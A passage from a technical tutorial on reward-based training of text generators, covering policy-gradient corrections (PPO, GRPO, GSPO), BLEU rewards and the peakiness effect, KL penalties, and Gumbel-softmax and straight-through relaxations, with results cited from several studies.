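To correct exactly for sampling from an older model, the program multiplies each output's contribution by $W = p_\theta(y \mid x)/p_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)$, which gives more weight to outputs that have become more likely. But $W$ is a product of one ratio per word, so small changes compound quickly. For a 30-word text, $W$ is 4.3 if each word has become 5% more likely and 0.21 if each has become 5% less likely. A few outputs can then dominate the update.

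PPO and GRPO use an inexact gradient to keep the variance down. They weight each word by its own ratio $\rho_{i,t}$, ignoring the ratios of the other words, and they clip that ratio. If $\epsilon$ is 0.2, a word in an above-average output stops contributing to the gradient once it has become more than 20% more likely than it was at sampling time, because the minimum in the objective is then a constant. The same happens to a word in a below-average output once its probability has fallen by more than 20%. Clipping keeps the model close to the one that produced the samples, but it biases the gradient by leaving out some words.

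GSPO, a later variant, uses one ratio for the whole text, the geometric mean of the word ratios, $W^{1/T}$. In the 30-word example this is 1.05 instead of 4.3. *ReSPO* (2026) points out that because the exponent depends on length, the correction weakens as texts get longer, and two texts of different lengths can receive the same weight even though their total probabilities have shifted by very different amounts.

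Clipping has no effect on the first update after sampling, because all the ratios are then exactly one and the gradient of the clipped objective equals that of the unclipped one. A developer who draws fresh samples for every update can therefore leave out the ratios and the clipping. If the developer also uses a leave-one-out baseline and divides by a constant instead of the length, the result is again an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected reward, up to a constant factor.

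## Setting up a policy-gradient run: starting model, exploration and reward scale

Policy-gradient methods train a model only on texts it samples, so the result of a run depends on the starting model and on how varied its samples are. If every sample scores zero, even an unbiased gradient estimate is of little use. The result also depends on the size of the rewards relative to the other terms in the update.

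### Why training starts from a competent model

Suppose an untrained network with a vocabulary of 10,000 words generates 20 words at random, and the reference also has 20. The chance of even one four-word match is about 3 in 100 trillion. In practice, unsmoothed BLEU is then zero for every sample, so the gradient estimate is zero too. A smoothed score would vary a little, but only when a word happened to match the reference.

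Ranzato and colleagues could not get plain REINFORCE to converge in a reasonable time when they started from a random model, even after adding a cross-entropy term to the loss. Training on cross-entropy first makes the search far smaller. One of their trained language models had a perplexity of 50, meaning it was about as uncertain at each step as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely words. An untrained model's perplexity is close to the size of the vocabulary.

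### Early systems: mixing cross-entropy with the reward

MIXER, which Ranzato and colleagues proposed in 2015, moves from cross-entropy to the reward in stages. After some epochs of cross-entropy training, it applies REINFORCE to the last two or three words of each sentence and cross-entropy to the rest. Each later stage extends REINFORCE back by another two or three words. With 15-word captions and steps of three, the fifth REINFORCE stage trains on the reward alone.

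Ranzato and colleagues reported gains over cross-entropy on all three of their tasks. BLEU rose from 17.74 to 20.73 for German–English translation and from 27.8 to 29.16 for captions, and ROUGE rose from 13.01 to 16.22 for headlines. But *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) found MIXER very sensitive to the schedule, the learning rate and the scaling of the baseline's gradient.

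Google trained its 2016 translation system without the schedule. Its engineers used cross-entropy until the model stopped improving, then switched to the expected GLEU score plus a cross-entropy term with a weight of 0.017. They sampled 15 translations per sentence and subtracted the mean reward from each translation's reward. BLEU rose from 38.95 to 39.92 for English–French but fell from 24.67 to 24.60 for English–German. Human raters scored the French output 4.46 out of 6 before the refinement and 4.44 after, and Google left the step out of its experiments on production data.

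Two years later, *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2018) tested several of these choices on Transformers, which had by then replaced recurrent networks. The best mixture gave cross-entropy a weight of 0.3 and the reward 0.7. On three language pairs, it raised BLEU by 0.46 to 0.75 points over training with cross-entropy alone, compared with 0.21 to 0.43 for the reward alone.

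Wu and colleagues used a weight of 0.3, compared with Google's 0.017, but they multiplied each BLEU score by the length of the reference. For a 25-word reference, their mixture is equivalent to a cross-entropy weight of $0.3/(0.7 \times 25) \approx 0.017$ on the unscaled score. A mixing weight copied from another system is therefore meaningless without the scale of that system's reward.

### Does the reward do the work?

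Gains this small could have causes other than the reward. Choshen and colleagues trained a German–English Transformer with BLEU as the reward, using one sample at a time, and its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the run with a reward of 1 for every output, the score reached 30.72.

A constant reward contains no information about translation, and its expected gradient is zero for the same reason that a baseline leaves the mean gradient unchanged. Individual updates are still nonzero. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 0.6 and every word earns a reward of 1. Sampling "is", which happens six times in ten, raises its logit by 0.4 times the learning rate, and sampling any other word lowers it by 0.6 times the learning rate. The average change is zero, but most updates favour the word that was already most likely. If that word has a probability of 0.9, nine updates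 in ten favour it. A translation model rarely samples from exactly the same context more than a handful of times, so in most contexts the rare, larger update in the other direction never happens.

The result is a sharper distribution, which Choshen and colleagues call the peakiness effect. They measured it by entropy, which falls as probability concentrates on fewer words. In the run with the BLEU reward, average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82. In a simulation with a constant reward, a single update lowered it from 2.9 to 2.85. Sharpening can improve output even if the model learns nothing new about the language, because it picks fewer odd words.

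In another simulation, Choshen and colleagues tested whether training could promote a better word that the model ranked low. They took word probabilities from a trained Transformer with a vocabulary of 30,715 and chose one word as the best. That word earned a reward of 2, the ten initially most probable words earned 1, and all others earned 0. Within 100,000 updates, the best word became the most probable only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates, roughly the number they estimate for a real training run. This matters because the real model ranked the reference word fourth or lower in about half of the contexts where its first choice was wrong.

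The simulation is somewhat harsher than real training. Each context had its own parameters, whereas in a real network an update in one context also changes the others. The rewards were never negative, so sampling a mediocre word always made it more likely. The distribution sharpened within a few hundred updates, usually before the differences in reward had much effect, and after that the best word was rarely sampled. Choshen and colleagues note that their simulations converged faster when rewards were centred on zero.

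#### The reply: results under domain shift

*Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Kiegeland and Kreutzer, 2021) repeated the comparison in two settings. In the first, a German–English model was trained on TED talks with cross-entropy, then on the same talks with BLEU as the reward. In the second, the starting model was trained on WMT 2015 data, and the talks were introduced only during policy-gradient training. The table shows BLEU on held-out talks with a beam of five, averaged over three runs.

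| Training | Same domain | New domain |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| BLEU reward, one sample | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Same, temperature 1.2 | 34.15 | 21.58 |
| Same, temperature 0.8 | 34.26 | 23.82 |
| Same, rewards rescaled to run from −0.5 to 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| Same, running-average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Same, baseline and temperature 0.95 | 34.51 | 24.86 |
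| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Cross-entropy on the reference translations | – | 29.38 |

On familiar data, the largest gain was just over half a point, similar to the gains in the earlier studies. On new data, the reward made a large difference, and minimum risk training added 6.7 points even though its objective is a biased version of the expected reward.

In the new domain, the constant reward did not change output quality, although it sharpened the model more than any other method. It raised the average probability of the model's first choice by 115%, compared with 95% for the BLEU reward with a baseline. The average probability of the reference word fell by 0.12 under the constant reward and rose by 0.10 under BLEU. The model therefore sharpens even without an informative reward, but the reward determines which words gain probability.

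An earlier result from Ranzato and colleagues also suggests that sharpening is not the whole explanation. Their headline-generation model scored 9.32 on BLEU when trained on BLEU, but only 5.80 when trained on ROUGE, below the cross-entropy model's 8.16. Sharpening alone should have produced similar models under the two rewards.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer attribute the studies' different results to the data. Choshen and colleagues used the WMT 2015 data for both the initial training and the policy-gradient training. A model that has already trained on a set of sentences has little left to learn from scores on its translations of them, so side effects such as sharpening account for a larger part of any gain.

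Even on familiar data, a constant reward added 0.41 points in one study and 0.01 in the other. The learning rate may explain the gap. The expected update from a constant reward is zero, so any effect must come from the noise in individual steps, which grows with the learning rate. Kiegeland and Kreutzer used a rate of 0.00001 on familiar data, and a constant reward then raised the probability of the first choice by only 1%. Choshen and colleagues list a rate of 0.005, with a warm-up and decay.

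A developer can test for the same problem with one control run. With REINFORCE and no baseline, the control run uses a constant reward. A constant reward has no effect under GRPO, so a GRPO control run needs random rewards.

### BLEU as a reward for large pretrained models

Large language models are a much stronger starting point than the translation systems of 2015, and GRPO supplies a baseline automatically. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) combined the two to train models to follow general instructions, using BLEU as the reward, which few researchers would have chosen for this task.

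In an initial check against human preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, BLEU with five reference answers written by strong language models agreed with the human choice in 74.2% of cases. A reward model with 8 billion parameters agreed in 76.7%, and always choosing the longer answer agreed in 65.1%.

The team collected 50,000 instructions, many of them writing tasks, with reference answers. They ran the starting model on all of them and kept the 5,000 on which its answers had the lowest BLEU. They then trained the model with GRPO for 1,250 updates, sampling eight answers per instruction and using smoothed BLEU as the reward. The table shows the average score on four instruction-following benchmarks, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini.

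| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, 8-billion-parameter reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Cross-entropy, one pass over the data | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Cross-entropy, 1,250 updates | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

Training with BLEU as the reward nearly matched training with the reward model on the larger Qwen model and did slightly better on Llama. Random rewards raised the larger Qwen model's score by one point and made the smaller one worse, so sharpening cannot explain the gains. In a blind comparison of 120 answers from the larger Qwen model, one of the paper's co-authors judged the BLEU-trained version at least as good as the version trained with the reward model in 67.5% of cases, and another did so in 52.5%.

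The last row of the table weakens the case for the method. Cross-entropy training on the same references, for the same number of updates, did better on both Qwen models and about as well on Llama, and it doesn't need to sample any text. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's results, too, cross-entropy on the new references reached 29.38 BLEU, compared with 27.08 for the best policy gradient, but they were simulating a developer who has scores and no references. A developer who has good references should try cross-entropy on them first, and expect a BLEU reward to add something only after that.

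The starting model mattered here too. Llama had probably seen few instructions in pretraining, and Chang and colleagues trained it with cross-entropy on the full 50,000 examples before applying GRPO. The Qwen models did worse with this preparation than with GRPO alone. A "competent" starting model is therefore one that can already produce some good answers to the inputs in question, and such a model may gain nothing from more cross-entropy training.

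The choice of inputs had an even larger effect. In smaller runs with 1,000 instructions, the larger Qwen model averaged 45.3 when trained on the hardest instructions, 40.7 when trained on a random selection, and 33.4, below its starting score, when trained on the easiest. This fits Kiegeland and Kreutzer's finding that the reward helps most where the model still has something to learn.

Sharpening also appeared in how answers began. After training on BLEU, the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", an opening found in under 1% of the references. Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a slight tendency from pretraining. When the reward came from the reward model instead, the most common opening was "Sure!".

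### What it costs to compute BLEU during training

BLEU is much faster to compute than a neural metric. Chang and colleagues measured 0.8 milliseconds per answer with SacreBLEU (the standard implementation), 4.8 with the Hugging Face version they trained with, and 39 with the 8-billion-parameter reward model.

Scoring time grows with text length and batch size. *TensorBLEU* (Filipek, 2025) moves the BLEU calculation to the GPU. It collects all the n-grams in a batch, gives each distinct one a compact number, and counts the matches for every text at once, so memory use depends on the n-grams present rather than on vocabulary size. For 256 texts of 1,024 tokens on an Nvidia A100, the time fell from 764 milliseconds to 19.

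The comparison was with NLTK, a Python library that processes texts one by one on the CPU, and did not include SacreBLEU. Even NLTK's speed may be tolerable. If a model needs 10 milliseconds per token, generating the batch takes about ten seconds, and NLTK adds 7 or 8%. The GPU version makes more sense for small, fast generators. The GPU version also computes BLEU on the model's own word pieces, so its scores depend on the tokeniser. Filipek recommends it for training only, with SacreBLEU for published results.

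### Settings and warning signs

**Samples per input.** Google used 15 samples, Chang and colleagues used eight, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer used five for minimum risk training. In the new domain, Kiegeland and Kreutzer's BLEU scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.09 with five samples, and 0.56 with one sample and no baseline. Both methods needed a similar number of updates to reach their best score, but using five samples means generating and scoring five times as much text. Results that change a lot with the random seed, or a validation score that fluctuates, suggest too few samples. If many samples for the same input are identical, the extra ones are wasted and the temperature is probably too low.

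**Temperature.** The program divides the logits by the temperature $\tau$ before the softmax, so values above 1 flatten the distribution and values below 1 sharpen it. In the three-word example, the probability of "volcano" is 0.10 at $\tau = 1$, 0.13 at 1.2 and 0.07 at 0.8. These differences add up over a text. The chance of never drawing "volcano" in 20 independent draws is 12% at $\tau = 1$, 7% at 1.2 and 24% at 0.8.

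With more exploration, low-ranked words are sampled more often. In Kiegeland and Kreutzer's same-domain runs, a higher temperature moved more reference words out of the lowest ranks, but BLEU did not improve. In the new domain, where the model's predictions were already uncertain, a temperature of 0.8 scored more than two BLEU points higher than 1.2. Too little exploration can also lower BLEU. Wu and colleagues lost 0.16 to 0.28 points when they replaced random samples with beam search outputs. A temperature of 1 is a sensible start. It is too high if sampled texts score far below the greedy output and contain stray words, and too low if entropy falls quickly and the samples become nearly identical. At any value other than 1, the program should also compute the log-probabilities in the loss at that temperature. Otherwise the loss uses a different distribution from the one that produced the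 samples, and the gradient is biased.

**Reward centring and scale.** In the new domain, a running-average baseline added almost two points to the plain policy gradient, and rescaling the rewards to include negative values added almost one. The rescaling used the lowest and highest reward in each batch, and taking them from all previous batches made the results worse. A learned baseline did not help Kiegeland and Kreutzer or Wu and colleagues, so the running average or the group mean is the better default. If nearly all advantages are positive, the rewards are not centred, and entropy usually falls with little gain in the metric. When Choshen and colleagues centred the reward, their model stopped learning, which they took as a sign that its earlier gains had not come from BLEU.

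Reward scale is a separate issue from centring. The Adam optimiser divides each gradient by its recent size, so reporting BLEU from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1 hardly changes the update when the loss contains only the reward term. If the loss also has a cross-entropy term or a KL penalty, the same change makes that term a hundred times weaker relative to the reward.

**Learning rate.** Policy gradients usually need a lower learning rate than cross-entropy. Chang and colleagues used 0.000001 for GRPO and 0.000005 for cross-entropy. Kiegeland and Kreutzer, whose translation models were much smaller, used 0.00001 on familiar data and 0.0001 in the new domain. The rate is too high if the validation score drops from the start and never recovers. When Choshen and colleagues raised their rate tenfold, early stopping returned the original model unchanged. If every run ends with exactly its starting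 score, as with the 20.35 for constant reward, the cause is probably the same. If reward and entropy are both flat after several hundred updates, the rate may be too low. Choshen and colleagues also advise against gradient clipping, which caps the size of an update. Clipping biases the gradient estimate, and the largest updates often come from the improbable words that exploration is meant to find.

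**KL penalty.** Many current training programs have no cross-entropy term and limit drift with a KL penalty instead. They maximise

$$J(\theta) - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right],$$

where $p_0$ is the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The expectation is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two models agree and grows as they move apart. If the model could represent any distribution, the best one would be

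$$p^*(y \mid x) \propto p_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}.$$

This formula helps in choosing $\beta$. If two translations start out equally likely and differ by 0.1 in reward, the better one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 0.1$. Lowering $\beta$ to 0.01 makes it about 22,000 times as likely, and the penalty hardly restrains the model. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which in effect multiplies $\beta$ by that deviation, so the penalty is weakest for inputs whose samples all score about the same.

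The penalty is too strong if the divergence stays near zero and the reward doesn't rise. It is too weak if the divergence keeps growing while scores on other metrics fall, or if answers to unrelated inputs start to use the same phrases. A model moving to a new domain needs a smaller $\beta$ because it has to change more than one being refined on familiar text.

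## Relaxing the words: soft tokens and straight-through gradients

A policy gradient uses only the score that a metric returns. Neural metrics such as BERTScore and COMET can also provide a gradient through backpropagation, which shows how to change each word's embedding to raise the score. This gradient differs from word to word, whereas REINFORCE raises or lowers the probabilities of all the words in a sampled text together. To let the metric's gradient reach the generator, a relaxation replaces each word's embedding with a soft token, a weighted mixture of word embeddings whose weights change smoothly with the model's parameters.

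### The expected embedding

The simplest soft token uses the model's own probabilities as weights. If word $i$ has probability $p_i$ and embedding $e_i$, the soft token's embedding is

$$\bar e = \sum_i p_i\, e_i.$$

In the cat example, the soft token is 60% of the vector for "is" plus 30% of the vector for "sat" and 10% of the vector for "volcano". Multiplying the row of probabilities by the embedding table gives this vector. Looking up a real word is the same multiplication, but the row has a one for that word and zeros elsewhere. Computing a soft token involves no random draw, so the gradient has no sampling variance.

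This method changes the objective, because it scores one average text, whereas $J$ averages the scores of real texts. The two are equal only if the score is a linear function of the embeddings, which is not true of any neural metric. The generator makes the same substitution internally when it continues from an average word instead of following each possible word separately. *SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a first-order approximation that fails when the probabilities are spread over many words. It also points out that a vocabulary has far more entries than an embedding has dimensions. Different mixtures can therefore produce exactly the same vector, and a network that receives the vector cannot tell them apart.

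Multiplying the logits by a constant $\alpha$ before the softmax sharpens the mixture. As $\alpha$ grows, the mixture approaches the most probable word, and the relaxation approaches greedy decoding. Goyal, Neubig and colleagues (2017), in *A Continuous Relaxation of Beam Search for End-to-end Training*, extended the idea to beam search. They replaced every choice of a best continuation with a sharpened softmax and mixed the hidden states of the partial texts in the same proportions. They increased $\alpha$ gradually, because at a high value the loss is flat almost everywhere and very steep near the points where a choice changes. With a beam of $k$ texts, the method takes about $k$ times as long as cross-entropy training. The loss must also be a sum over word positions, which BLEU is not, and they suggest counting wrong positions instead.

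### A relaxed optimum above any real word

A small example shows what the change of objective can do. Suppose "is" scores 0.5 and "sat" scores 1.0, and the metric gives a mixture the weighted average of the two scores plus the product of their weights. The extra term is zero for either word alone, so the metric is correct on real text. With a weight of $w$ on "sat", the relaxed score is

$$0.5(1-w) + 1.0\,w + w(1-w) = 0.5 + 1.5w - w^2.$$

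At $w = 0.75$ it reaches its maximum of 1.06, which is higher than any real word's score. If the model then samples words with these probabilities, its average score is $0.25 \times 0.5 + 0.75 \times 1.0 = 0.875$, although always choosing "sat" would score 1.0.

The slope of the true expected score is 0.5 at every $w$, while the relaxed slope is $1.5 - 2w$. The two are equal when both words are equally likely, at $w = 0.5$. Above that, the relaxed slope is too small, and above $w = 0.75$ it has the wrong sign, so further training would make the better word less likely. More samples or a larger batch would not help, because the error is entirely bias.

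Greedy decoding would still choose "sat" at the relaxed optimum and score 1.0, so in this case the bias only hurts a system that samples. This is partly luck, because with three words, a large enough bonus for mixing "is" with "volcano" would remove "sat" from the optimum. Metrics aren't trained on mixtures, so their scores for them are largely accidental, and training will push the generator toward mixtures that happen to score high. A developer can detect this by scoring sampled text alongside the soft text during training. If the relaxed score rises and the real one doesn't, the model is exploiting the mixtures.

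### Gumbel-softmax

This error tends to be smaller when the mixture is closer to a single word. Sharpening the expected embedding moves it closer, but always favours the same word, whereas $J$ is an average over random samples. *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole, 2016) introduced a way to sharpen and sample at once. Another group independently discovered the same Gumbel-Softmax distribution and called it the concrete distribution.

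The method starts from an exact way of sampling. The program draws a number $u$ between 0 and 1 for each word in the vocabulary and computes $g = -\log(-\log u)$, which is called Gumbel noise. It adds the noise to the log-probabilities and picks the word with the largest sum. This procedure, the Gumbel-max trick, selects every word with exactly its own probability. All the randomness is now in the noise, which doesn't depend on the parameters, and the only step without a usable derivative is picking the largest sum. Gumbel-softmax replaces that step with a softmax:

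$$\tilde y_i = \frac{\exp\big((\log p_i + g_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

Suppose the noise for "is", "sat" and "volcano" is 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3. Adding each word's log-probability gives totals of −0.31, 0.30 and −2.60, so "sat" has the highest total, although "is" has twice its probability. At a temperature $\tau$ of 1, the soft token is 34% "is", 62% "sat" and 3% "volcano". At 0.5 it is 77% "sat", and at 0.1 it is 99.8% "sat".

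The Gumbel temperature changes how much weight the other words keep, but not which word gets the most weight, whereas the sampling temperature in policy-gradient training changes how often each word is sampled.

### The straight-through estimator

A generator that reads its own output also reads the errors introduced by mixing words. Gu, Im and Li (2018) warn in *Neural Machine Translation with Gumbel-Greedy Decoding* that these errors accumulate along the sentence, so later words deteriorate even at a small temperature, especially in a pretrained model.

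The straight-through estimator avoids this by using the real word in the forward pass and the soft token in the backward pass. A program needs one line for it:

$$y = y_{\text{hard}} - \text{sg}(\tilde y) + \tilde y,$$

where $y_{\text{hard}}$ is the row with a single one for the winning word, and sg, for "stop gradient", marks a value that backpropagation treats as a constant. The two soft terms cancel numerically, so the generator and the metric both receive an ordinary word. In the backward pass only the last term has a derivative, so the gradient flows through the soft token.

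An older version uses the plain probabilities, without the noise, in the backward pass. Its backward pass is the same whichever word the program drew, so it is a poor match when that word was unlikely. Gu and colleagues tested both versions on Czech–English translation. The version with noise did better, by a larger margin when the generator sampled its words than when it decoded greedily.

The plain Gumbel-softmax did better in Jang and colleagues' experiments. In a model of handwritten digits with 20 ten-way choices, its loss was 101.5, compared with 107.8 for the straight-through version. Studies of text have found the opposite. Xu, Niu and Carpuat (2019), in *Differentiable Sampling with Flexible Reference Word Order for Neural Machine Translation*, report that straight-through consistently did better in their preliminary tests. In Nel's *GRADE* (2026), which tunes a language model to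 write positive film reviews, the plain version had exploding gradients, with norms sometimes above 200, while the straight-through version stayed stable. A likely reason is that the digit models were trained on soft inputs from the start and made their choices in one or two layers, whereas a pretrained language model has been trained only on real words and makes dozens of choices in a row.

### Bias and variance as the temperature falls

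To see what the temperature does in the two-word example, suppose "sat" has a probability of 0.75, where the expected embedding gives a gradient of zero. The true gradient of the expected score with respect to the logit of "sat" is $0.75 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.094$.

| Temperature | Gumbel-softmax, mean | Standard deviation | Straight-through, mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
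| 1 | 0.042 | 0.08 | 0.017 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.13 | 0.040 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.084 | 0.35 | 0.081 | 0.61 |

Both means approach 0.094 as the temperature falls, and both standard deviations grow. The standard deviations grow because the derivative of the softmax contains a factor of $1/\tau$ but is close to zero unless at least two words have some weight. For two equally likely words, the word with less weight has more than 5% of the total in 90% of draws at a temperature of 1, in 15% at 0.1 and in less than 1% at 0.005. At very low temperatures, the gradient is therefore almost always near zero but occasionally very large.

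REINFORCE with a baseline of 0.875 has the correct mean here and a standard deviation of 0.11, which is better than most entries in the table. A relaxation therefore helps little with a single word. It becomes useful in longer texts, where the scores of all the other words add noise to REINFORCE's gradient for each word. If the metric averages independent word scores, a relaxed gradient for one word doesn't involve the others. Real metrics and generators connect the words, so the advantage is smaller in practice.

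The straight-through column also makes the method look less biased than it generally is. At low temperatures, the mean estimate is the average of the metric's slopes at the two real words, multiplied by $p(1-p)$. This equals the true gradient only because the relaxed score in the example is quadratic. With a more complicated score, some bias remains at any temperature. Paulus, Maddison and Krause (2020), in *Rao-Blackwellizing the Straight-Through Gumbel-Softmax Gradient Estimator*, note that straight-through estimates are not known to be unbiased for any objective, whereas the plain Gumbel-softmax estimator is unbiased for its own relaxed objective.

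#### Choosing a temperature

Jang and colleagues suggest annealing the temperature, starting high and lowering it during training. For one task they used $\tau = \max(0.5,\, e^{-rt})$ at step $t$. With $r = 0.0001$, the faster of the two rates they tried, the temperature reaches 0.5 after about 7,000 steps. For another task they kept the temperature at 1.

There is little evidence that annealing helps in text generation. Gu and colleagues compared fixed temperatures of 5, 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005 in translation, and training worked best at 0.5. At 5 the BLEU score fell sharply, which they attributed to bias, and the lower temperatures led to vanishing gradients. Annealing did not help. Nel set the temperature to fall from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps but stopped training after 250, when it had only reached 1.82, so the experiment did not test low temperatures. Xu and colleagues used a temperature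 of 1 and halved the Gumbel noise, which makes the draws closer to greedy decoding. A fixed temperature between 0.5 and 1 is a reasonable first choice for a straight-through generator. Gradients that are mostly zero with rare spikes suggest the temperature is too low, and a falling score on sampled text suggests it is too high.

#### Averaging over the noise

The Gumbel-Rao estimator of Paulus and colleagues removes part of the variance at low temperatures without changing the bias. Many noise draws select the same word, and the straight-through gradient depends on which one occurred, even though the text and its score are identical. The estimator first draws the word, then draws $K$ sets of noise that would all have produced that word, and averages the softmax derivative over them. The metric still scores only one text, so the extra work is limited to $K$ softmaxes over the vocabulary at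 each position.

In the two-word example at a temperature of 0.1, ten noise draws reduce the standard deviation from 0.61 to 0.31. Infinitely many would reduce it to 0.26. The mean stays at 0.081 throughout. The remaining variance comes from the choice of the word itself, and only more sampled texts can reduce that. Paulus and colleagues derive the general rule:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{V_{\text{noise}}}{BK} + \frac{V_{\text{word}}}{B},$$

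where $B$ is the number of texts in the batch. A larger batch reduces both terms, so averaging over noise helps most with small batches. It can also reduce bias indirectly, because a developer can afford a lower temperature once the noise is under control. *Beyond ReinMax* (2026) describes the same trade, with low bias and high variance at small temperatures.

Paulus and colleagues tested the estimator on parsing arithmetic expressions and on image models, where it trained faster and gave better results. Evidence from text generators is lacking. Kim (2026), in *VGAS*, applied it to sequences of DNA, proteins and small molecules, but to steer a frozen model during generation. A later alternative, gapped straight-through, drops the noise from the backward pass and shifts the logits by a fixed rule so that the drawn word has the highest logit by a set margin. *Revisiting the Gumbel-Softmax in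 MADDPG* (Tilbury, Christianos and Albrecht, 2023) compared several estimators on nine tasks in which agents move on a grid. Gapped straight-through gave the largest gains, with returns up to 55% higher than with the ordinary straight-through version. This result may not carry over to text generators, which choose among tens of thousands of words rather than a handful of moves.

### The full training loop

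For a generator that writes word by word, one training step with straight-through words works as follows.

1. The generator reads the input, such as a source sentence, and computes the logits for the first word.
2. The program adds Gumbel noise, finds the winning word and computes the soft token at the chosen temperature.
3. It combines the two with the straight-through formula into one row of weights, $y_t$.
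4. It multiplies $y_t$ by the generator's embedding table and feeds the result to the generator as the next input.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the end marker wins or the text reaches a maximum length.
6. It multiplies every $y_t$ by the metric's embedding table, adds the embeddings of the source and reference if the metric needs them, and computes the score.
7. It backpropagates through the negative of the score, usually with a KL penalty added, and the optimiser updates the generator. The metric's own parameters stay fixed.

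With plain soft tokens, step 3 uses $\tilde y_t$ alone. With expected embeddings, the program also skips the noise.

The gradient reaches each word by two routes. One leads directly from the metric to the word's weights. The other leads back through later words, because step 4 made each word part of the input for the next. This second route carries information that REINFORCE can only obtain by trial and error, for instance that an early choice of verb made a good ending unlikely. It also causes the instability, because the gradient passes through one softmax derivative per word, each with a factor of $1/\tau$, and a long product of such factors can vanish or explode.

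Gu and colleagues also found training unstable when their only reward was the log-probability that a second translation model gave to the output. The generator's BLEU score dropped dramatically. They fixed this by adding an entropy term, which rewards the generator for keeping its distribution spread out. They note that the combined objective amounts to minimising a KL divergence from the second model.

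Xu and colleagues showed that the loop can train a translation model, although they did not train it on a metric. The model generated a translation with straight-through words, and they trained it to maximise the probability of the reference, using a soft alignment to allow for differences in word order. BLEU rose by 0.5 to 1.0 points over cross-entropy on three small translation tasks. A method that relaxed scheduled sampling and used a word-by-word loss barely improved BLEU, so the choice of loss probably mattered at least as much as how the gradient was passed through the words.

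### What the method requires

The metric must be differentiable with respect to its input embeddings, which rules out ordinary BLEU and human raters. Its code must also accept embeddings in place of word indices, which a commercial scoring service is unlikely to allow. When the reward in Kim's experiments had no gradient, the method used a policy gradient with a leave-one-out baseline instead.

#### Vocabulary

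The generator and the metric must also use the same vocabulary. Each $y_t$ is a row of weights over the generator's vocabulary, and it multiplies the metric's embedding table, so the table's rows must stand for the same entries in the same order. Nel built the reward model from the same 4-billion-parameter language model as the generator, which guarantees a match, and lists the requirement as a limitation of the method.

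If the generator and the metric have different vocabularies, the developer can build a matrix that maps each entry in one to its counterpart in the other. This works for words that both vocabularies keep whole. But if the generator has "volcano" as one entry and the metric splits it into "vol" and "cano", one position must become two, and every later position shifts. A straight-through generator produces real text, which the program could retokenise for the forward pass, but it would still need a rule for passing the gradients of the two pieces back to the one word. It is simpler to choose a metric from the same model family as the generator. MetricX-25, for example, started from Gemma 3, so a generator from that family is a natural choice.

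#### Memory

A policy-gradient program can generate text without storing intermediate results, then compute the log-probabilities of the finished text in a single parallel pass. It does not need to backpropagate through the metric. A relaxation must backpropagate through the metric and every generation step, so the program has to store or recompute their intermediate results.

Soft tokens also take up memory. With a vocabulary of 150,000 entries, one copy of their weights for 16 texts of 500 words occupies 2.4 GB at two bytes per number. Nel computed the Gumbel-softmax over only the 256 most probable words at each step, which would reduce that figure to around 10 MB. The model then can't sample any other word during training, which adds a small further bias. Nel also used gradient checkpointing, which saves memory but takes more time because it discards intermediate results and recomputes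 them in the backward pass. Even so, the experiment processed one text at a time, with at most 64 new tokens, on a GPU with 80 GB of memory.

A less computationally demanding variant would block the gradient at step 4, where the word re-enters the generator. The program could then generate text in the ordinary way, save the random seeds and recompute all the soft tokens in one parallel pass. Blocking the gradient removes the long product of softmax derivatives and the resulting instability, but it increases bias because the gradient ignores the effect of each word on the words after it.

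#### Length and the end marker

Stopping is also a discrete choice, and it needs separate treatment. In the loop above, generation stops when the end marker is chosen, and the metric scores a text whose length is already fixed. No gradient compares stopping with continuing, because the words that would have followed were never generated. If the metric also strips the end marker from its input, the decision to stop has no direct effect on the score. *GRADE* sets a minimum of 8 and a maximum of 64 new tokens and describes no other treatment of the end marker. That may be enough for a sentiment score, but it is riskier in translation, where a text that stops early leaves out part of the source.

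One remedy is to generate up to a fixed length and give each position the probability that the text is still going. If $\epsilon_i$ is the soft weight on the end marker at step $i$, position $t$ counts with a weight of

$$m_t = \prod_{i<t} (1 - \epsilon_i).$$

In BERTScore, these weights can enter the averages over words, so the score changes smoothly as the end marker gains probability. But even small end-marker weights compound over many steps. If the end marker has a weight of 0.1 at every step, position 21 counts for only 12% of its full weight. To avoid this, a developer can instead use cross-entropy to control length, by adding an ordinary teacher-forced loss on the references, and monitor the average output length during training.

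### Soft inputs during training: the evidence from SofT-GRPO

Straight-through words keep the generator's inputs real, but the forward and backward passes no longer match. Experiments by Zheng and colleagues indicate how much the inputs matter. Their models solve mathematics problems by "soft thinking", in which the reasoning is made of Gumbel-softmax tokens and only the final answer is in real words. A program checks the answer, and a version of GRPO trains the model, treating the Gumbel noise as the random choice to reinforce.

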